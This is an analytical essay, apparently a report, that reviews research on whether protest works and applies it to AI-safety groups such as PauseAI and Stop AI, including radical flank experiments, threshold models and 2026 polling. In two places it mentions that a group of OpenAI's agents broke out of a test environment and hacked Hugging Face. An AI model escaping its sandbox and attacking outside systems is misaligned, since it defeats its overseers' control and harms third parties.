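The Women's March study has a weak instrument problem. Rain did not predict how many people marched, so the researchers used a statistical procedure to choose a combination of weather measures that did. Choosing the instrument this way makes a false positive more likely.

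Dickens could combine only the Tea Party and Women's March studies into an estimate of votes per protester. On average, an extra 0.1% of the population protesting raised the vote share of the side they favoured by about 1.2 percentage points. Dickens concluded, with 90% confidence, that protests work in some contexts.

This estimate rests on only two studies, and researchers may have run others, found no effect and never published them. Dickens tested how much this could matter by adding an imaginary study with no effect for each real one. The estimate fell by almost half and was no longer statistically significant. Dickens thinks this test is deliberately harsh, but it shows how much the estimate depends on unpublished studies. *Protest movements*, a review by Social Change Lab, argued that five positive results out of five would be very unlikely by chance. That argument holds only if researchers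 would also have published negative results.

Another problem is that researchers study famous protests, and all five cases were large, nationwide and American. Their demands were popular enough to draw crowds across the country, whereas a permanent ban on superintelligence may sound more extreme. When a reader asked whether this left very little evidence about smaller protests, Dickens agreed but still expected them to work if large ones did.

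Holly Elmore, who organises protests for PauseAI US, replied to the review that the studies would not have changed her approach much whatever they found. She thinks even a small protest helps to build a movement and shows real commitment, because getting people to turn up is hard. She compares protest to persuasive writing, which people use without statistical proof that it works. That is a reasonable way to choose tactics under uncertainty, but if the benefits can appear anywhere in the movement and at any time, no study could show that a protest had failed.

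### Most recent American protests changed little

The best solution to the problem of famous cases is to study all the large protests of a period. In *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, Gethin and Pons (2024) used a database of nearly every protest held in the United States from 2017 to 2022. They identified 14 waves of protest, on subjects including gun control, immigration, the environment, race and gender equality.

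They first looked at the whole country just before and just after each wave began, using Twitter posts, Google searches and frequent opinion surveys. They then compared places that had many protests with places that had few. If support for gun control rose from 50% to 54% where there were many marches, and from 50% to 53% where there were few, they would attribute one point of the rise to the extra marches, not all four. Economists call this *difference-in-differences*. It works only if support would have changed by the same amount in both kinds of place without the extra marches.

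Protests produced a great deal of activity online but had minimal effects on people's views, their votes or voting plans, and the laws that politicians proposed and passed. In an earlier version of the paper, Gethin and Pons called the effects on opinion and voting "precise null effects", meaning that the estimates were close to zero with a narrow margin of error, so the study could have detected a substantial shift.

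The protests after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020 were the exception, increasing support for the Democrats and leading to more legislative activity on racial issues. Gethin and Pons think this suggests that protests which break the rules achieve more than orderly ones. But the Floyd protests were also exceptionally large and followed a killing that millions of people had watched on video, and we can't tell from one case which of these features mattered. The protests in the study generally caused no backlash unless they turned violent, which agrees with Wasow's finding.

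Reviews of studies on a single cause can look much more positive. An article reposted by Vote Earth Now describes a review of 50 recent studies of climate protest. The review found that protests tended to move media coverage and public opinion towards the climate cause, and that even disruptive ones did not seem to backfire. It found much less evidence that they reduced emissions. Gethin and Pons are probably a better guide to what a typical protest achieves, because they counted the protest waves that had no effect.

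Their results do not contradict the Tea Party findings outright. The Tax Day rallies started a movement whose members organised, raised money and campaigned in elections for the next year and a half, whereas many later marches were one-day events. Weinberg notes that climate marches drew 400,000 people in New York in 2014 and 250,000 in 2019 but did not become a sustained effort. Gethin and Pons may also have missed slow changes like those that followed Earth Day, since their data end in 2022.

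### What do legislators notice?

Elections are a slow way to influence legislators, so some researchers have studied legislators directly. Wouters and Walgrave's experiment is especially useful because they randomly assigned politicians to see different versions of a protest, so existing opinions could not explain why one version persuaded more than another.

Wouters and Walgrave showed Belgian politicians television reports of protests that varied in how respectable, united, numerous and committed the protesters seemed. They then asked the politicians how important the issue was, what position they took and whether they meant to act. Numbers and unity persuaded them most, but the politicians' existing views also strongly influenced their answers.

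Respondents described their intentions minutes after watching a short film, when no lobbyist or party leader was pressing them to do the opposite. The experiment shows that a demonstration can affect what politicians think, but not how long the effect lasts or whether it holds when they vote. Still, its results are a warning to AI campaigners, because London's two winter marches were small and the two crowds asked for different things.

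In *The Political Power of Protest*, Gillion looked at real decisions instead and found that civil rights protests from the 1960s to the 1990s had a small but detectable effect on members of Congress. Politicians noticed a protest more if it had over 100 participants, lasted more than a day, or involved political organisations, police, arrests, injuries or property damage. Several AI marches have had more than 100 people, but few have lasted more than a day. Protests that get noticed also don't necessarily persuade, as the coverage of the 1968 riots showed. And because Gillion did not have a natural experiment, the protests that Congress noticed may have been about issues it was already going to take up.

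### Gamson's 53 groups

Gamson's study of American protest groups covers the longest period of any study here. He measured success by whether a group won acceptance and whether it won new advantages. To avoid favoring famous movements, he sampled 53 groups from a long list of challengers. Twenty groups won both acceptance and new advantages, 22 won neither, six won only new advantages, and five won only acceptance.

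Only one of the 16 groups that wanted to remove or replace their opponents won new advantages, compared with 25 of the 37 groups with less threatening aims. Gamson also found that six of the eight groups that used violence made gains, while none of the seven groups that suffered violence without using it made any.

These figures are correlations, and the finding on violence shows how they can mislead. Gamson himself thought that groups tended to use violence when they were already strong and impatient, so their success may have come from their strength rather than from the violence. The sociologist Jack Goldstone later reanalysed the data and argued that timing mattered more than organisation or tactics, because groups tended to win during national crises.

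The finding on aims is more useful for AI campaigners, but they have to work out how it applies to their demands. Campaigners who demand a pause are not trying to remove OpenAI and Anthropic in Gamson's sense, because a pause would leave both companies in business. Demanding a permanent ban on the companies' most ambitious work would come much closer, and they would probably resist it as a threat to their existence.

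### The 3.5% rule

Activists often say that a movement can't fail once 3.5% of the population takes part. The rule comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who worked with Maria Stephan on a dataset of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. All the campaigns aimed to overthrow a government, drive out an occupying power or win independence for a territory. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones. Chenoweth then noticed that every campaign in which at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak had succeeded.

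Chenoweth published several cautions about the 3.5% threshold in 2020. Two campaigns, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011, had passed it and failed. The figure describes past campaigns and does not predict future ones, and most successful campaigns never reached it. It also came from movements that were not trying to reach a number. A group that works only to fill the streets for one day could reach 3.5% without the broad support that crowds of that size used to indicate.

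In the United States, with about 343 million people, 3.5% of the population is about 12 million. In the United Kingdom, with about 69 million, it is about 2.4 million, or about 2,400 times the roughly 1,000 people who joined PauseAI UK's march in November 2026. The 1982 New York rally for a nuclear freeze drew about 0.4% of Americans.

Reaching the threshold would not ensure a change in AI policy, because the rule depends on how dictatorships fall. A dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to obey, and some of them will refuse when the crowd includes their neighbours and relatives. An AI company can continue training a model without the crowd's obedience. Elected governments can also wait for a crowd to go home, because they lose office through elections.

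In democracies, a small movement that organises for the next election can achieve more than a much larger one that doesn't. Polls suggested that between 15 million and 26 million Americans, about 5–8% of the population, joined the 2020 protests against police violence, though over several weeks rather than on one day. The House of Representatives then passed a police reform bill, but the Senate did not. By the police's estimate, about 750,000 people, more than 1% of the British population, marched in London in February 2003 against war in Iraq, and Britain joined the invasion the next month. The Tea Party's first national rallies drew less than 0.3% of Americans and may have helped to change the makeup of the House.

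### How strong is the evidence for each effect?

| What protest might change | Best evidence | Main reason for doubt | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public attention | Online activity rose sharply around recent American protest waves | Attention can fade quickly | Strong |
| Votes | Tea Party rallies and the Women's March | Most waves from 2017 to 2022 had no measurable effect | Moderate |
| Public opinion | Earth Day, the Tea Party and the Floyd protests | Same as for votes, and the Earth Day effect was small | Mixed |
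| What legislators think and how they vote | Belgian experiment; about one extra conservative vote a year after the Tea Party rallies | Small effects, or intentions only | Limited |
| National policy that an organised industry opposes | Case histories of nuclear power and genetically modified food | Costs, accidents and trade also affected the results | Weak |

The evidence on national policy is the weakest, partly because it is the hardest outcome to study. Researchers can compare votes across thousands of counties, some with rain on the day of a protest and some without, but a national law passes or fails only once. Social Change Lab's review also gave its lowest confidence rating to the claim that protest can influence policy. Protesters may have more influence on laws than anyone has measured, but there are also good reasons to expect less. A law has to get past committees, leaders and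 sometimes courts, and an industry can lobby at each stage for years after the protests end. AI companies have the money to do this, and a pause would threaten their main business, unlike anything the Tea Party or the Women's March asked for.

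## Do radicals help or harm the moderates?

Studies that use rainfall to estimate how protest affects votes treat a movement as a single group, but most movements contain factions that disagree about tactics. Some AI campaigners march lawfully while others chain office doors shut, and neither faction can make the other stop. The lawful marchers therefore cannot avoid the radical flank effect, the help or harm that radicals bring to moderates in the same movement.

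### Contrast and taint

Radicals can help moderates by *contrast*. A march for a pause may look extreme to someone who has never seen an AI protest, but reasonable to someone who has just read about a blockade. Radicals can also harm moderates by *taint*, when people judge a whole cause by its most alarming members. Cathy Rogers, a research consultant with Social Change Lab, told Transformer that confrontation can draw so much attention to a subject that "all boats rise", but that violence in particular can tarnish the whole movement.

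Herbert Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, classifies a group as radical or moderate by how far outsiders see its aims, language and tactics as legitimate, so the same behaviour can be radical in one place and ordinary in another. A climate activist who commented on Social Change Lab's research wrote that standing alone in the street for 15 minutes would count as radical in Singapore, where even a lone protester needs police permission.

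### White donors and the civil rights movement

Haines, the sociologist who coined the term "radical flank effect", tested the idea on the American civil rights movement by examining donations. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), the study covered seven major organisations between 1952 and 1970. As more radical Black organisations became active, white donors gave more to moderate ones such as the NAACP, and Haines found no sign of the expected "white backlash". According to Social Change Lab, the radical organisations included the one led by Martin Luther King.

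Donations are better evidence than survey answers, because donors give up money. But donors in the 1960s were also watching police attack peaceful marchers on television, and they may have given to the NAACP for that reason, without comparing it with more radical groups. Simpson and colleagues add that the influence could run the other way, with a group turning to radical tactics because a moderate rival is already attracting more attention.

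### What experiments have found

Randomised experiments avoid this problem. In Simpson and colleagues' animal-rights experiment, radical tactics lowered average support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, but raised support from 5.01 to 5.25 for the moderate group that participants read about next.

A second experiment repeated the test with climate groups. Some participants read about activists who held peaceful marches, and others about activists who damaged fossil-fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then read about a moderate group that lobbied governments and organised petitions. Support for the moderate group averaged 73 out of 100 among people who had read about the radicals and 69 among the rest. Willingness to sign its petitions or attend its events was also about four points higher among those who had read about the radicals.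 That is a small effect, because individual answers typically differed from the average by about 28 points.

Radical aims did not help the moderates in the same way. In the animal-rights experiment, demanding an end to all use of animals reduced a group's support even more than its tactics did, but did not significantly change support for the moderate group. In the climate experiment, demanding an end to fossil fuels within a year did not significantly affect any measure of the moderates' standing. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public takes actions more seriously than mission statements. If so, Stop AI's call for a permanent ban would do little to make PauseAI's call for a pause look like a compromise.

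These experiments favoured contrast because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, whereas a newspaper reader might read about a blockade and then, two months later, a lawful march. Simpson and colleagues accept that with a longer gap, people might carry their dislike of the radicals over to the moderates.

Later experiments have given mixed results. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies in which people read invented newspaper articles, one about a campaign for greener food at a British university and the other about a campaign against fracking in the United States. In the British study, with 485 participants, the presence of a violent group raised support for the peaceful one. In the American study, with 455, the main result was that the violent group lost support. People who already sympathised with the American campaign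 reacted more strongly to the tactics than others.

A much larger French experiment, reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found no benefit to moderates. In it, 8,001 citizens read about a peaceful march, an occupied office building, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. Compared with a control group, those who read about the extreme actions supported the activists less, were less willing to join the climate movement and were less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax on fossil-fuel companies, with larger drops for more extreme actions.

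Simpson and colleagues had found no such damage to the wider cause, so the experimental results conflict on this point too. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, an early version of *The Activist's Dilemma* (Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, 2020), supports the French result. In three experiments, on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and protests against Donald Trump, extreme tactics made people identify less with the movement and therefore support its cause less. The dilemma is that tactics such as blocking traffic or damaging property also get more publicity. Feinberg and Willer later worked on the flank experiments with Simpson, so the same researchers have produced evidence for both taint and contrast.

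Two other teams found that people disliked the protesters but did not turn against their goals. Joly, a researcher at the Free University of Berlin, tested reactions to climate activists who obstruct the public and found no significant effect on support for the activists' goals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments by Nylund and colleagues in which 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain read about either a peaceful rally or a blockade with spray paint. The blockade alienated people from the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider climate movement.

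| Experiment | Radical tactics | Effect on moderates or the wider movement | Effect on support for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues | Blocked offices, damaged property, threw stones | Small gain for moderates | None found |
| Dasch and colleagues, Britain | Harassed and injured people | Gain for moderates | Not the main outcome |
| Dasch and colleagues, United States | Violent protest | Mainly a loss for radicals | Not the main outcome |
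| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Occupied offices, blocked transport, damaged infrastructure | No gain for moderates; fewer people willing to join | Loss |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* | Blocked traffic, damaged property | Less identification with the movement | Loss |
| Nylund, in Anthropocene Magazine | Blockade and spray paint | No loss found | None found |

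### The motorway blockade of November 2022

Social Change Lab looked for the effect outside an experiment. Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects, had told its researchers that it would disrupt the M25, the motorway around London, from 7 to 11 November 2022. The researchers surveyed 1,741 people beforehand and reached 1,415 of them again afterwards. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much older and more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Markus Ostarek and co-authors published the study in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024.

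The rise alone is weak evidence that Just Stop Oil caused it, because the COP27 climate summit was in the news at the same time. The researchers therefore looked at changes in individuals, and found that the people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew the most also warmed the most to Friends of the Earth. Greater awareness did not go with greater support for climate policies, which they take as a sign that the summit did not cause the link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for Friends of the Earth.

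That is reasonable, but the measure of awareness was poor. The researchers also asked about an organisation that did not exist, and around 60% of respondents said they had heard of it. Some of the link may therefore come from people who like to seem informed and supportive. Respondents were also no more willing to sign a petition, donate or attend an event for Friends of the Earth. Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for disruptive climate campaigns, gives the rise as 50.4% to 53.7%, or about two million people, in its *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). Those figures measure support for the group's goals, not for the group itself.

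Just Stop Oil's choice of target may have mattered. After it blockaded oil depots in April 2022, Social Change Lab's polling found that willingness to act had risen. After the motorway protests, there were weak signs that people already sceptical about climate policy had become more so. The researchers suggest that the public sees disrupting the oil industry as more legitimate than disrupting drivers.

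### Unpopular protest and policy

Extinction Rebellion's occupation of central London in April 2019 is the most quoted case of disruption that worked. Parliament declared a climate emergency on 1 May, and in June the government put into law a target of net-zero emissions by 2050. But ministers had asked their official advisers to study such a target in October 2018, before the group had staged any major protest, and schoolchildren were also striking over the climate that spring. Extinction Rebellion probably made it easier for politicians to act quickly, but the target was already on the agenda. Later, in October 2019, London commuters dragged activists off the roof of a train, already a low-carbon way to travel. Waging Nonviolence considers the group's action against trains a likely mistake.

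Insulate Britain provides clearer evidence on attention. After it began blocking roads in September 2021, mentions of insulation in British newspapers doubled over the following months, according to Energy Monitor. But gas prices were rising steeply that autumn, which gave editors another reason to cover insulation. Rising bills probably also helped the moderate groups that later won changes in policy.

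The best-documented campaign is Just Stop Oil's, which lasted from 2022 to 2025. When activists threw soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* in October 2022, critics said they were alienating people from their cause (Davis, 2022, *Just Stop Oil*). *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) tests that charge using newspaper archives and opinion polls. Davis and Finnerty disclose that they have belonged to other climate groups that use civil disobedience.

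Just Stop Oil's campaign was very good at getting into the news. In April 2023 Extinction Rebellion, which had given up disruption, held a march at least a hundred times the size of Just Stop Oil's largest protest, but Just Stop Oil's actions that month got more coverage. Articles about oil and gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after a surge in coverage of Just Stop Oil. Despite this attention, only 16% of the public viewed the group favourably, and in a small survey only 17 out of 250 people could say roughly what it wanted.

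Public concern about climate change barely changed over those years. Support for banning new licences fell in the summer of 2023, mostly among Conservative voters, and had recovered by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues think the government's talk of energy security caused the fall, because few voters knew that the ban was Just Stop Oil's demand. The Labour government elected in 2024 went ahead with the ban, and Just Stop Oil declared victory and stopped its protests. Berglund and colleagues say it is impossible to know whether any party would have acted differently without the campaign.

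Just Stop Oil's campaign did more harm to the right to protest. Ministers cited the group to justify tougher laws, which the police then used mainly against its members, and in July 2024 a judge sentenced five activists to between four and five years in prison. In 2023 only 29% of people thought prison was the right punishment for a non-violent protest such as blocking a road, but dislike of Just Stop Oil led most people to welcome its activists' sentences in a later poll.

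Berglund and colleagues conclude that "the jury is still out" on the radical flank effect. They say that surveys around real events give it very little support.

### When radicals turn violent

The evidence is less favourable to groups that use violence. Wasow's finding that the 1968 riots reduced the Democrats' share of white votes is the best-known example. Dasch and colleagues cite research showing that an unexpected riot in Barcelona reduced support for the movement against austerity, and that Green parties lost votes in places near environmental sabotage. In a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, by contrast, conservatives seemed to give more support to the protesters' main policy goals where nearby protests mixed peaceful and violent action.

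Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock studied a more extreme case, in which unarmed campaigns tried to overthrow governments or free territories while armed groups fought for the same cause. They found that an armed flank had no significant direct effect on whether the unarmed campaign succeeded, but it was associated with lower participation, which lowers the chance of success. People who would join a march may stay home if they expect shooting. AI campaigners are nowhere near an armed struggle, but they also need ordinary people to feel safe attending protests.

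### Blockades over AI

PauseAI's ban on illegal protest helped create its main radical rival. Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI but wanted to use civil resistance, so they founded Stop AI in San Francisco in 2024, according to Morgan (2026). Its members blocked the entrances of AI companies and sometimes chained the doors.

On 22 February 2025, activists padlocked a chain across the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could continue on the pavement nearby, but they refused to move. One of them, a 69-year-old retired teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, used a *necessity defence* in court, arguing that she had broken the law to prevent a much greater harm. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for her and said that companies should have to give rigorous guarantees of safety.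 IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* reports that the jury convicted her in June 2026.

The judge dismissed one of the four charges, interfering with a business, on free-speech grounds and sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven (Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*). She entered jail on 14 August and is believed to be the first person jailed for a protest against AI. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher in Montreal, said she might be remembered as the Rosa Parks of AI risk. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict showed that protesters cannot endanger the public to advance a cause (NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*).

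Parks had a mass boycott behind her within days, while about 20 people came to hear Stop AI announce Kaufmyn's sentence. Kaufmyn's jailing attracted international coverage, but researchers have not measured how it affected opinion of PauseAI. PauseAI's recruitment jumped after frightening news about AI itself. Its weekly sign-ups doubled after a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, and this was already the case before Coxon resigned. Kaufmyn has since turned her attention to San Francisco's City Hall because she thinks it is legislators who need to stop the companies.

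Others have taken up disruption. On 10 August 2026, police removed 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office after a two-hour occupation (Wilkins 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). In London, Pull the Plug interrupts industry events. A Guardian article that Formosa Deportiva reposted describes four members planning to disrupt a dinner where an executive of the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak. They unfurled a banner, shouted and were pushed out, then posted a video.

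Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who had never done anything like it, wanted to show people who feel powerless that they can confront executives, make them uncomfortable and get some answers. Another member stood on a chair at an AI conference and gave a speech that drew 153,000 likes on Instagram. Michaël Trazzi told Transformer that a one-day protest does not pressure a company and that activists need to come every day and be "actually annoying".

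Maxime Fournes of PauseAI calls direct action "extremely counterproductive" and predicts an "immune response" from society. Fournes thinks lawbreaking gives AI companies an excellent opportunity to call campaigners criminals and turn the public against the whole movement.

Just Stop Oil's history supports half of this argument. The government used an unpopular group to justify harsher laws, but voters did not turn against climate policy because of the group. Interrupting a dinner is also much milder than stopping traffic, and the people it inconveniences work in the industry or came to hear from it. But in the French experiment, even occupying an office building reduced support for the activists. Fournes has good reason to keep PauseAI lawful, but less reason to think that Pull the Plug's stunts will ruin the cause for everyone.

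### Threats and attacks

In November 2025 Kirchner fell out with the rest of Stop AI, whose new leader, Matthew Hall, wanted to talk less about extinction. According to Hall, Kirchner hit him several times after the group refused to give Kirchner access to its funds, and said that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner later apologised, and the group expelled him. When he disappeared, a member warned the police that he might be a danger to people at AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Members of Stop AI said they knew of no specific threat. The group restated its commitment to non-violence and took on mentors from Extinction Rebellion. PauseAI condemned Kirchner's actions and stressed that it had no connection with him. As of February 2026 he was still missing, and friends said he had been under great strain.

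Actual attacks followed in April 2026. On the 10th someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home, and police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that he had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack and said violence was "antithetical to everything we stand for". Within two days police also arrested two people over shots fired at Altman's home, then released them pending investigation. They reportedly had no link to the first suspect. The same month an attacker opposed to data centres fired into the home of an Indianapolis politician.

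In September vandals smashed windows at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and at a nearby software company, and left graffiti urging people to burn data centres (Wilkins, 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*). Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning about the dangers of AI. Far-left or anarchist groups have also claimed attacks on infrastructure in France and Germany over the climate and AI.

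People disagree about whether lawful campaigners share any responsibility. In Fortune's *Meet the anti-AI groups facing questions after the attack on Sam Altman* (2026), Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the campaigners, argues that apocalyptic language can radicalise young, anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. Some activists share this worry. After Kirchner's disappearance, Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, asked people to stop saying that AI might kill everyone by 2027.

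Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warns against confusing people who want to destroy technology with people who want regulation or a pause. He expects more anti-AI violence if governments ignore demands for accountability, transparency and democratic control. This implies that lawful organising can make violence less likely by giving angry people something useful to do. Transformer makes the same argument and adds that decades of warnings about climate change did not produce a wave of attacks on oil executives. The comparison is limited because someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone by 2030 will feel more desperate than someone worried about sea levels in 2100. There have been only a handful of attacks, and their motives are partly unclear, so they cannot show whether lawful organising makes violence more or less likely.

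Moderate groups have tried to protect themselves by keeping their distance from radicals. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman about two weeks after hiring him as head of public engagement, when clips emerged of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want to shut the work down.

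### What a young movement can expect

The studies of the contrast effect looked at moderates whom people already knew or had just read about. Half of British adults said they supported Friends of the Earth before the motorway protests began. Far fewer people know PauseAI, so many will first hear of AI protest through a report of a blockade or an attack, with no moderate group in mind for comparison. Radicals are then more likely to taint the moderates than to help them by contrast. Social Change Lab also suspects that the contrast effect works best in large movements, where the public can easily tell the factions apart.

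AI protest groups are hard to tell apart, partly because their names are similar. Stop AI chains doors, while Stop the AI Race holds lawful marches. PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug disagree about direct action, yet they marched together in February. Simpson and colleagues expect the contrast between moderates and radicals to be stronger when moderates publicly separate themselves from radicals, and weaker when opponents persuade people that they are all one group. Joint marches make it easier for opponents to persuade people of this.

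Local campaigns against data centres seem less likely to be harmed by radicals. Seven months after the shooting in Indianapolis, voters in ten states backed nearly every restriction on the ballot by large margins. A voter in a small town usually knows the people collecting signatures and has little reason to blame them for a crime elsewhere. This is only one case, and nobody has measured whether the shooting lost the campaigns any votes.

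Disruption would probably still bring attention, since that is the most consistent finding from the climate campaigns. But AI has had plenty of alarming coverage since September 2026, so campaigners gain less from a stunt that only puts it in the news. They may gain more from stunts that get one demand across, which Just Stop Oil mostly failed to do. Climate Matters' *How (radical) protest affects publics*, from researchers in Hamburg, advises radical and moderate groups to stress the same grievances and to check regularly whether the public still tolerates a tactic. This advice conflicts with PauseAI's need to keep its distance, although PauseAI could repeat a demand without endorsing the people who chained a door.

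Researchers could test most of this directly by showing people reports of a Stop AI blockade or a peaceful march, with a control group that sees neither, and waiting a week before asking what they think of PauseAI. The wait would give taint time to develop, which earlier experiments did not. The survey would not measure the legal risk, however. If a legislature responds to blockades with tougher protest laws, those laws will also apply to PauseAI's marchers, whatever the public thinks of the group.

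## Will protest over AI become a mass movement?

Moderates and radicals in AI protest are still competing for crowds of about 1,000 people at most. A mass protest would need at least ten times as many in one country. Polls suggest that tens of millions of people fear what AI will do, but nearly all of them don't protest. Whether they start to depends partly on how people decide to join a crowd.

### Why similar publics produce very different crowds

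Someone who would feel exposed among ten marchers may be comfortable among ten thousand. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, models this by giving each person a *threshold*, the number of other people who must join before that person does. Thresholds are low for people who care a lot about the cause or have little to lose, and higher for people who care less or risk more, such as a teacher without a secure post deciding whether to strike.

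In Granovetter's example, 100 people are standing in a square where a riot could start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0, one a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anybody. The person with threshold 1 joins next, then the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows by one person at a time until all 100 have joined.

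Granovetter then replaced the person whose threshold was 1 with someone whose threshold was 2.

| | Original crowd | Crowd with one person replaced |
|---|---|---|
| **Thresholds** | 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 |
| **Average threshold** | 49.5 | 49.51 |
| **After the first window breaks** | The person with threshold 1 joins | Everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so nobody joins |
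| **Final number of rioters** | 100 | 1 |

The two crowds of 100 differed by only one person, but newspaper readers would conclude that a mob of radicals had filled the first square and that the second had held one troublemaker and many solid citizens.

The same reasoning works for any mix of thresholds. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If a share r of the crowd has joined so far, the share who will have joined at the next step is F(r). The crowd stops growing when

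F(r) = r

because everyone willing to join a crowd of that size is already in it.

Thresholds in a real population would probably cluster around an average. Suppose the average among 100 people is 25, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely thresholds vary, is 12. The rule then gives a final crowd of about four. If the standard deviation is 13, nearly everyone joins. The average threshold is the same in both cases, but in the second a few more people are willing to go first.

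A poll of average feeling could not distinguish these two populations, which is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of protest. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, think the problem is less severe for large groups. In their computer simulations, people occasionally joined too early or held back too long, as real people do. With this randomness, every 100-person crowd near Granovetter's tipping point grew to include almost everyone, compared with only about a quarter of such crowds without it. Crowds of 1,000 reached almost full participation even faster, but the outcome in groups of ten remained hard to predict.

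If this is right, the strength of feeling across a country predicts protest better than the riot example suggests. But neither study measured the thresholds of real protesters, and most people judge a protest by whether their friends and colleagues are going. A national march therefore begins as thousands of small groups, each of which may not get started.

### What people told pollsters in late 2026

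Support for a pause is wide but depends on how the question is worded. In mid-September, just after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Public First polled people in six countries for Politico. The share who agreed that AI was already good enough and development should pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Between 30% and 40% preferred to continue for the sake of "significant benefits". More than half in every country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

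Americans were more supportive when the question described a law. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68% supported Sanders and Casar's bill, as did 63% of Republicans (Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*). The results came out a day after Coxon resigned, so most of the interviews probably took place before the warning. Public First found much weaker support among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, with 44% for a pause and 40% against, according to the Ukrainian site Irtafax. Part of the gap may come from Public First's wording, which reminded people of what they would give up.

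Many people also want both to slow AI development and to stay ahead of China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely, and that most thought their country had to develop it faster than China. These wishes conflict if the United States pauses alone, but a treaty that slowed both countries could largely satisfy both. Milder demands were more popular. In a Quinnipiac University poll that month, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

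Far fewer Americans consider AI important to their vote than worry about it. In October the polling centre AP-NORC asked American adults which issues were among the most important to their vote. The economy came first with 85%, followed by the cost of living with 84%, health care with 69% and the war with Iran with 64%. AI had 35%. In the AP Voter Poll, a survey of more than 100,000 people during the midterms, about six in ten said AI would do more to hurt society than to help it, but only about a quarter called it a "crucial" factor in their vote (Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026)). When voters had to choose a single top issue, about four in ten chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for all other issues, including AI (PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026)).

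Low salience limits what politicians will do, as supporters of a nuclear freeze found when Reagan won 49 states, but it is a weaker explanation for small crowds. If 100 million Americans voted, about 25 million considered AI crucial, and a march of 20,000 would need fewer than one in a thousand of those people. There are enough worried people for a mass protest, but few of them belong to a group that would ask them to come.

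### What the alarms of 2026 did for recruitment

Worry about AI can quickly turn into participation. PauseAI's weekly sign-ups doubled to about 100 after OpenAI's agents hacked the website Hugging Face, and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. Formosa Deportiva reports that PauseAI was also holding protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, which may have brought in some of the new volunteers.

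Emma, the bartender who joined Pull the Plug's stunt at the Nvidia dinner, became involved after both events. Her case suggests that the effect of alarming events can add up, so that someone who ignores the first may join after the second.

The September surge produced far more volunteers than marchers. PauseAI has groups in 17 countries, so even 681 recruits average about 40 per country, and London's November march only kept pace with earlier growth. If attendance keeps doubling every seven months from about 1,000, London will reach 10,000 after about 23 months, in the autumn of 2028, and 20,000 the following spring. Few trends this steep last that long, but a single large incident could also push attendance far above this forecast.

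Joseph Miller noticed a change while handing out leaflets outside Brixton station in London, where somebody stopped to talk every few minutes. Many worried that pupils were losing the ability to think, or that colleagues were producing sloppy work with AI. Young people were more likely to mention AI killing everyone. Alarm about extinction can therefore attract people with much more ordinary complaints, and they may not stay if the campaign focuses only on superintelligence.

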